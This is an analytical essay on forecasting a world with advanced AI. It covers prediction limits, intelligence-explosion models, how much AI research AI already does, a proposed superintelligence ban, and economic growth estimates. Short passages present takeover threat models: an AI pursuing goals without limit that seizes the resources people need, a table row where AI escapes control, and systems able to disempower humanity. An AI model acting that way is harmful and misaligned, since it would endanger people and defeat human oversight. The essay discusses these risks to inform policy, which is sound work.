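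Sumner also expects prediction to fail earlier than Vinge did. He thinks almost all forecasting becomes impossible once AI is the dominant force in the economy, which would include his middle scenario of human-level robots. Vinge thought prediction would fail only if there were superhuman minds. Without them he expected only "a glut of technical riches", which is fairly close to Sumner's middle scenario. Sumner describes that scenario in some detail, even noting that oceanfront homes would remain scarce, so he evidently finds it easier to predict than his general claim implies.

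### Whether such a world is beyond prediction

Neither Vinge nor Sumner sets out the reasoning formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. We predict what an agent will do by modelling its reasoning.
2. We cannot model reasoning far above our own.
3. So we cannot predict what will happen once such agents direct events.

Chess is a counterexample to the first premise. In the usual rating system, a player whose rating is higher by d points can expect to score, on average,

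1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a win as one and a draw as half. The best programs are something like 750 points above the human champion, although ratings for people and programs aren't strictly comparable. The formula then gives about 0.99. Anyone can predict that the program will win, and nobody needs to predict its moves. Someone who could reliably do that would be just as good at chess.

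The prediction works because we know the program's goal. If its programmers had secretly built it to lose, the same rating would badly mislead us. We are unsure what goals a superintelligence would have, so the example shows only that if we knew them, we could expect the system to achieve much of what it aimed for, by means we wouldn't foresee.

Hal Finney, a programmer, made a different argument against this conclusion in a September 1998 email debate, preserved in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson, Vinge and others, 1998). He argued that even if we understood a superintelligence no better than insects understand us, as people often say, we might still predict the parts of its behaviour that mattered to us without following its thoughts. He pointed out that insects do rather well. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often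 correct, and lice and cockroaches thrive around us.

His examples are all survivors, though. The dodo's instincts had also served it well for a very long time, but they didn't prepare it for sailors. Simple models of a more intelligent species work until that species does something new, and people expect a superintelligence to do new things.

The second premise holds for only some kinds of superhuman mind. Hanson could describe his fast copied minds in detail because they reason as people do. Another contributor to the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that large organisations already produce things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. Even so, outsiders can forecast a good deal about aircraft makers.

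The premise is more convincing for minds of a better kind than ours, and the Unique Games proof is a small example. Moshkovitz knew the problem as well as almost anyone, but the central construction still struck her as "alien craziness". She did know what had been proved, and a computer had checked the proof. People may often know that a result is right without knowing how anyone could have thought of it. This fits the milder claim Vinge retreated to in 1998, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

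Some limits apply to any mind. Nothing can get a reply from the nearest star in less than eight years, and energy used for one project isn't available for another. Mathematics also sets limits, and AI has just proved some of them. If VP ≠ VNP, there is no fast way to compute permanents by addition and multiplication, so even a superintelligence cannot find one. OpenAI also proved in November that the work of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers must grow roughly as n^2.25 or faster. Planners can rely on such results in any future, but the results still allow an enormous range of outcomes.

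So the argument shows only that we can't foresee the methods or inventions of such a system, and that we can't foresee the broad outcome unless we know its goals or who controls it. It doesn't show that we can predict nothing. Hanson complained in 1998 that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes would follow. That is somewhat unfair, because if we don't know the system's goals, we also can't tell whether the changes would be good or terrible.

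### Several futures in one scenario

Although Vinge argued that the future beyond the Singularity is hard to predict, in 1993 he described three possible outcomes: human extinction, a world that keeps human-like minds as components of larger ones, and a golden age with lives as long as the universe allows. He also hoped that people might become superhuman through better links with computers, until a reviewer pointed out that this could create a sinister elite. In 1998 he ranked several routes to the Singularity by likelihood, though he said it would be foolish to bet.

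*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, finds the same mixture among current experts. Those who expect extinction think they can predict the outcome but not the details. They argue that most goals require energy, materials and computing power, so a system that pursued almost any goal without limit would eventually take what people need to live. Others expect the first country or company with superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming military power. The remaining group thinks AI will replace much human work but leave economies and states recognisable, which is closer to Sumner's middle scenario. Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and this may affect how they classify experts. The paper quotes widely differing estimates of the risk of extinction: above 95% from Yudkowsky, 50%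 from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

Under the *Five Worlds* post, Yudkowsky and Barak disagreed about how minds far more capable than their own would behave. Yudkowsky argued that an AI wouldn't need one strange obsession to be dangerous. It could have thousands of desires, most of them easy to satisfy, and the rest could still require all the resources of the nearby galaxies. Barak replied that hardly any human goal requires resources on that scale, and that an AI which couldn't foresee the distant future would have good reason to preserve other species in case they proved useful. His argument gives some reason to expect caution, but people who value wild species have still destroyed many of them, and keeping some humans in reserve would be a poor outcome for the rest.

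| Version of the third scenario | What happens to people | The response it seems to call for |
|---|---|---|
| AI is benevolent | Abundance | Little regulation, and perhaps faster development |
| One government or company controls AI | Whatever the controller decides | Get there first, or prevent anyone from doing so |
| AI escapes control | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Stop development everywhere, by force if necessary |

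These responses contradict one another, so a planner has to split the scenario into its different versions before deciding what to do about AI. The undivided scenario can still be used for narrower purposes, such as forecasting when a level of capability will arrive. It may also be enough for a question that has the same answer in every version. Sumner notes that there would be little reason to worry about the public debt if the outcome were either fabulous riches or extinction, although there might be if a single company ruled.

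Aaronson and Barak suggest instead that policymakers might concentrate on the less extreme worlds, however likely the extreme ones are. They reason that regulation is unnecessary if AI is going to be benevolent, and that ordinary regulation would delay the end by only a few years if AI is going to kill everyone. But they treat the outcome as already settled. If safety research or a delay could move even a few percentage points of probability from the third row of the table to the first, it would be among the most valuable things a government could do, and a planner would see this only by considering the rows separately.

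## Whether AI that can do all human work would stop there

Sumner's middle scenario can last only if AI that does nearly every job stays short of superintelligence. Whether that description is coherent depends on what counts as superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. Speed superintelligence does whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together vastly outperform any group that exists today. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far cleverer, perhaps by as much as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

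### Billions of human-level minds

Sumner's robots would never tire and could share whatever they learned, so they might already be a collective superintelligence. Bostrom illustrated collective superintelligence with a planet whose inhabitants are no cleverer than we are but a million times as numerous. A billion robots would add far less than that, only about as many working hours as today's human workforce supplies.

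But most jobs don't produce new ideas, and companies could assign far more machines than people to the jobs that do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers a single company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives

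10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 20 million

Chan and colleagues estimate the number of AI researchers that could be run, each doing a full day's work every day. The whole world employs about ten million human researchers. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

Numbers can't always replace cleverness, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, won a very hard game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Other problems have to be solved one step at a time, so extra minds would spend most of their time waiting. Twenty million human-level researchers might therefore be superintelligent at work they can divide up, such as screening drugs, but no better than a good university department at a problem that one person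 has to understand as a whole.

People would also find it easier to keep up with human-level AI than with quality superintelligence. Even if nobody could read everything human-level AI produced, an expert with enough time could understand any one piece of it. Some of a quality superintelligence's work would be too difficult for any expert to understand.

So the middle scenario makes sense if quality superintelligence stays out of reach. However, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence of any one form could in time create the others, and twenty million AIs doing research without tiring would presumably try to do so.

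### Good's argument

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect them to succeed. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good started with a machine already far above us. An argument against the middle scenario can start lower:

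1. Human work includes AI research.
2. Machines that can do all human work can therefore do AI research.
3. More AI research produces better AI.
4. So AI keeps improving after it reaches human level.

The first premise is hard to deny, but Sumner says the robots do *almost* all jobs, and AI research could be one of the exceptions. That would be odd, since Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies know their own work best. Even if AI research were an exception, progress wouldn't stop, because human researchers would keep improving AI as they do now, with better tools.

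The second premise depends on which humans the machines can match. A machine could be competent at every job and still lack the few ideas a year that move a field forward. Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The premise still holds if "all human work" includes the best researchers' work, but full automation is then harder to reach. A world in which robots do 99% of jobs while a few hundred people choose the direction of AI research would still fit Sumner's description. Those people would have millions of capable assistants, though, so progress would be unlikely to stop.

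Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In the International Monetary Fund note *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues likewise call intelligence explosions "not inevitable", because of diminishing returns and the need to check results. The reply is that better AI also enlarges the research workforce, which better chips did only indirectly. For an intelligence explosion to occur, the workforce would have to grow fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

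Even if every round of research improves AI, the total improvement may be small. If the first round makes AI 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, AI never becomes more than about 21% better than it was at the start. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. There is no obvious reason for most of them to lie near the human level.

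Training data may be the exception. Language models learn largely from what people have written, and a system that learns by imitation might level off near the best people it imitates. AI got past this limit in mathematics and programming by learning from its own attempts, which a computer could check. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely this approach works. In biology, for example, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment. A plateau near the human level is therefore most plausible in work that nobody can grade quickly, such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. If AI levelled off in such work but kept improving rapidly in mathematics, the result would still be a version of Sumner's middle scenario.

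### Whether progress would speed up or slow down

Economists often describe research with an equation for the quality of a technology, here AI software, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

R is research effort, and the exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower λ means that some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

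While people do the research, R grows slowly. Once AI does all of it, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with a multiple of A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

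Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The doubling provides twice as many researchers, which would double the growth rate, but ideas are now harder to find, which divides it by 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.41, and the next doubling takes about eight and a half months. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the next doubling takes about 17 months.

| Doubling of A | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
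|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten together (about a thousandfold improvement) | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |

In the fast case, the infinite series of doublings takes a total of 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, at which point the equation makes A infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He says it would be prevented because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. In the fast case the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours, but training a leading model can take three months. If rounds can't become shorter than some fixed length, A stays finite at every date, however much each round achieves.

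This kind of minimum time prevents A from reaching infinity in a finite time, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. If each round took three months and tripled A, A would still grow 81-fold in a year. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines replace people in the loop, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off at some ceiling.

Software also keeps improving in the slow case, but a thousandfold improvement takes 75 years. Sumner rules out superintelligence only for the medium term, and progress this slow could be enough to support that claim. Whether it is depends on how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, which nobody knows.

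Ord points out that A in the equation usually stands for efficiency, so the model describes a "labour explosion" of ever more AI researchers with the same ability. In Bostrom's terms, this is collective superintelligence. The model leads to quality superintelligence only if we also assume that some of those researchers find out how to build a better mind, or that more efficient training makes models smarter. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing power would make current systems good at everything, because there is no clear way to score the results of some kinds of work.

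### Estimates and the shortage of experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio λ/β from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Any value above 1 implies acceleration, but the 90% ranges are wide, and in two of the three areas they extend below 1, in one case to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

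A λ of 1.40 looks too high. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that the speed would at most double, because researchers get in each other's way. A likely explanation is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came partly from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they also mention errors that would make the estimate too low, such as leaving out improvements that developers make after pretraining.

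People in the field disagree widely about how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster with the same chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If the pace of progress rises as a power of research speed, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, on Anthropic's estimate and about 0.43 on Redwood's. These figures aren't directly comparable with λ, since overall progress also includes growth in computing power, and the values for software alone would be higher. Still, both are far below 1.40.

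The figures are low because researchers have to test their ideas on computers. An analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if the tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this, because it reduces the computing power needed for the tests and the largest runs by the same proportion. But developers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and twenty million AI researchers might learn to do this much better. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and want companies to disclose how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

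The shortage of computing power matters less if AI can also improve chips and help make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and more chip production about 80%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that speed each other up, while a growing economy pays for more of all of them. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, so Ord's point about the minimum time per round applies.

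These findings are not fully independent. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, and he and Korinek co-wrote both the simulation and the paper by Chan and colleagues.

The chip loops are a particular problem for the middle scenario, which depends on something preventing an intelligence explosion. The most credible limit is a shortage of chips, which might hold AI back for a long time if people had human-level AI but few robots, because building factories is slow. But Sumner's middle scenario includes billions of robots that can do almost any job, including building chip factories, so this limit is weakest there.

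### How much AI research AI already does

Companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
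2. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did.
3. A separate copy of Claude graded AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 for no AI to 5 for AI that works entirely alone.

Claude "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. It did not reach level 5 on any of the work, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

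Claude both studied the tasks and graded them, so the figure could contain errors that a human grader would notice. The rise from under 1% is probably too large to come only from grading errors, but leading 26% of the work doesn't mean producing 26% of the progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that the amount of code can increase hugely while research increases much less, if other work is the bottleneck. For example, if researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding will only double their output.

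OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents at the company were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. But high-level planning was a minimal part of their output, and people still chose the priorities. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

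Deciding what to try next may be the last part of research that people hand over to AI, and AI is getting better at it. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The best outside evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range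 of 1.5 to 2.8, though the multiple falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

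A doubling of pace isn't yet an explosion, because human researchers still guide the work and the company keeps adding chips. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution is still below the level at which progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, though probably approaching it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners reconsider any scenario in which AGI is a long way off if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If work that Claude leads counts as substantially automated, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold in August.

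If AI research stays more automated than physical work, millions of AI systems will have spent years trying to build better AI before robots do almost all jobs. The scenario with human-level robots but no superintelligence requires that these systems failed or that people stopped them.

### A stop by choice

The bill from Sanders and Casar would be a way to stop them. It would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

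The ban would probably not produce the middle scenario, because the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, count human-level AI as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that could do almost all human jobs would meet this definition, so it would be illegal. A country that enforced the ban would stay in something like Sumner's slowdown scenario.

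Sanders's office described the ban more narrowly, as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Under that wording, human-level AI would be legal, so the ban would cover Sumner's third scenario but not the second. The choice between "match" and "surpass" would determine whether general-purpose AI could legally automate most human work.

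Even the stricter wording would allow some automation. The definition concerns cognitive performance, so it would permit a nimble robot with limited cognitive ability. A company might also build separate systems for jobs such as accounting and plumbing, none of them broad enough to meet the definition. But if they all ran on the same general model, a regulator could argue that they were easy to modify into a single broad system.

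Either wording would be hard to apply to machines that surpass nearly everyone at mathematics but still struggle with ordinary office work. Whether they match or surpass people "across a broad range" depends on which tasks a regulator tests and how many the machines have to pass.

To hold AI at the human level, a government would also have to restrict research. When OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra models in August, researchers cut the computing power they used for one type of training on those models by 59% within a week. They moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A ban on one class of system could likewise leave companies free to spend computing power on the research that leads to the next one. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how far capabilities can rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular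 AI research in data centres.

Other countries would have to stop too, and the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements. Verifying these agreements would be harder than counting large data centres, because the same computers can be used to run human-level AI workers or to research their successors.

A limit on each system's capability would also let companies run as many systems as they could afford. Under the narrower wording, one company could legally run twenty million human-level researchers, which is close to what Bostrom meant by collective superintelligence. The bill's summary also covers AI systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which might include such a group. But a regulator who tested the systems one at a time could find each one legal.

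## How fast each world's economy would grow

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by orders of magnitude. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu calculated that it would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth in the near term. A model by Korinek from the same year allows productivity to grow more than 18% a year after AGI arrives. Much of the gap arises because Acemoglu counted tasks that AI could already do reliably and profitably, while Korinek assumed AGI. AI researchers' estimates tend to be nearer the high end.

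The historical record also supports the sceptics. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet have all arrived since then without visibly changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest article on AI, suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. Someone who expects faster growth can reply that every earlier machine left plenty of work that only people could do, so the record doesn't cover a machine that can do all of it.

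### Weak links

A desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones argues that this is because a person still has to decide what to compute. Deciding is a weak link, a task that production can't do without, so its scarcity limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy around this idea. The model's most important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, firms use only about 5% less of it relative to the other. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, while engines and wheels have one close to zero, since no number of spare wheels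 will make up for a missing engine. When the elasticity is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

The arithmetic is simplest at 0.5. Total output Y then depends on the amount done of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, according to

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

where each a is a fixed weight for that task's importance. The sum works like the time needed for a job whose steps come one after another. If one step takes up a share s of the total and a machine makes it instant, the job takes only 1 − s as long, so the same worker gets through 1 / (1 − s) times as many jobs. For the whole economy, s is the share of total costs that goes on the tasks in question. Making 2% of the economy's tasks infinitely abundant, measured by cost, multiplies output by about 1.02. Making 90% of them abundant multiplies it by 10, and 99% by 100.

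For any elasticity σ below 1, the multiple is

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiple, σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country at most about 2% richer at any of these elasticities. The one-third row uses Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for mental work, which assumes that mental work earns half of all pay. Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's journal article, replacing all cognitive labour affects half of the economy's inputs and raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives the same 19% with an elasticity of 0.2.

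How much a 19% gain would raise annual growth depends on how long it takes. Over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year, nearly doubling the historical growth rate. A 50% gain over ten years would add about four points a year.

In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They based it on estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because those estimates also include the substitution that comes from automating more tasks. They also point to the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing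 share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

This is good evidence that the elasticity has been below 1, but weaker evidence for any exact value. The table shows that the exact value matters a lot once machines do most of the work. The estimates also come from ordinary price changes, while the formula applies them to a price that falls to zero.

### What automation did after 1950

Jones and Tonetti argue that the economy kept growing despite its weak links because machines kept taking over more of them. They used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. In US private business, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did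 at theirs.

They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken on a new task after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. This is the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't account for. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered.

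The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks. If they took over tasks only half as fast, the minimum gap between machines' progress and people's falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in private business in that case. The finding holds up better when the elasticity changes. At an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is still at least 57%. At 0.5 it is 134%, which means productivity would have fallen.

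### Two simulations of the future

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran the model with two sets of assumptions.

In the first case, AI continues the historical pattern of private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their improvement outpaced people's by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations stop being usable around then.

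The explosion happens only if machines eventually take over every essential task. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth ultimately falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Under the first set of assumptions, however, the economy follows almost the same path in both cases for 75 years, so during that time a government couldn't tell from growth statistics which case it was in.

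Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They have since changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after its author heard Jones speak, quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fast simulation. Jones's slides from May, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show the same 13% under the label "Moore's Law Everywhere".

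### The argument over pace

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes most of the difference to how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti found that machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, the remainder halves every 35 years, so the share of tasks that people do would fall only from 19% in 2023 to about 11% in 2050. But the blogger expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work around 2030. He argues that once people are no longer the weak links, their slow improvement can't hold growth back, and the elasticity of substitution between their tasks and the machines' tasks no longer matters.

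He adds that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many kinds of task had much effect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related complaint about an earlier draft of the paper, saying that an economist could have built the same model ten years earlier. In the model, research improves every task at once, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because whoever removes one stands to make a fortune. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI that improves itself, and it has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model with them.

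Jones and Tonetti defend their pace mainly with history. The rate of automation in private business has stayed near 2% a year since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000, despite computers and the internet. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. He and Tonetti think people will probably keep some jobs for several decades at least, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. They call the slow simulation one of two extremes and expect a mixture of both.

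A general-purpose machine could break a 70-year average, so the critics are right that the average can't settle the question. But the blogger's date for robots looks early, because humanoids were still slow and rare in factories in 2026, and manufacturers would then have to build hundreds of millions of them. Coey's point about research aimed at bottlenecks seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on a particular date and it describes what robot companies are already doing.

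### The case for explosive growth

A country that adds machines without adding workers soon runs out of people to use them, so each extra machine produces less than the one before. Robots that can do every job remove this limit, because they are both machines and workers. Part of their output can pay for more robots, which produce more output. If robots make everything, the growth rate is

g = i × p − d

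where i is the share of output that people invest, p is what a robot produces in a year divided by its price, and d is the fraction of robots that wear out each year.

Suppose a $30,000 robot produces $60,000 of output a year and a third of all robots wear out annually. If people invest 20% of output, roughly as they do now, the economy grows about 7% a year. If they invest half, it grows about 67% a year. But if each robot produces only $30,000 a year, investing 20% isn't enough to replace the robots that wear out. So full automation leads to fast growth only if robots produce enough relative to their price and people are willing to invest enough of their output instead of consuming it.

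With these numbers fixed, growth is fast but steady. It accelerates if robots and AI also do the research that makes robots cheaper and better, because p then keeps rising. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models with this feedback. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, growth in these models could become double-exponential, where the growth rate rises exponentially, or hyperbolic, where output would reach infinity on a definite date.

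Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024), two prominent proponents of the idea of "explosive growth", meaning growth far above recent rates, reviewed the arguments for it. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu gave it roughly 50% odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They thought regulation, physical limits or trouble making AI do what people want could prevent it.

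Physical limits are the hardest to dismiss. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are the only inputs, so automating all human tasks removes every weak link. A real economy also needs land, copper and electricity, and AI can't create more land. The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts that energy will be a bottleneck after 2030 but still expects 30% growth. Building things quickly also costs more than building them slowly. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, includes this extra cost for computing hardware and other equipment.

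Sumner's middle scenario has robots doing almost all jobs, but the weak-link formula implies that growth could depend heavily on the few they don't do. If machines made 99% of today's work, measured by cost, practically free over 50 years, an elasticity of 0.5 would mean output rose a hundredfold, adding nearly 10% a year to growth. With an elasticity of 0.2, output would roughly triple, adding only 2.3% a year.

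### What the survey respondents expected

Karger and colleagues directly asked economists, people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, superforecasters, and members of the public to forecast growth. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than the invited group, so the researchers reweighted the answers, which changed the results little.

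Each forecaster gave probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capability in 2030, then forecast the economy both overall and assuming rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

| Group | Number of people | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth, 2045–2049, all scenarios considered | The same, if progress is rapid | Labour force participation in 2050, if progress is rapid |
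|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% |
| Public | 401 | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% |

The probabilities are averages and the economic forecasts are medians. For the rapid scenario alone, economists gave a probability of 14%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

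Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, is now about 62% in the United States. Economists expected it to fall to about 59% by 2050 even with slow AI progress, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute only the further four-point fall to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs.

Growth of 3.5% would be high for a rich country today, but the US economy grew about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973. If the economy grew at the economists' rapid rates, it would be about 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies.

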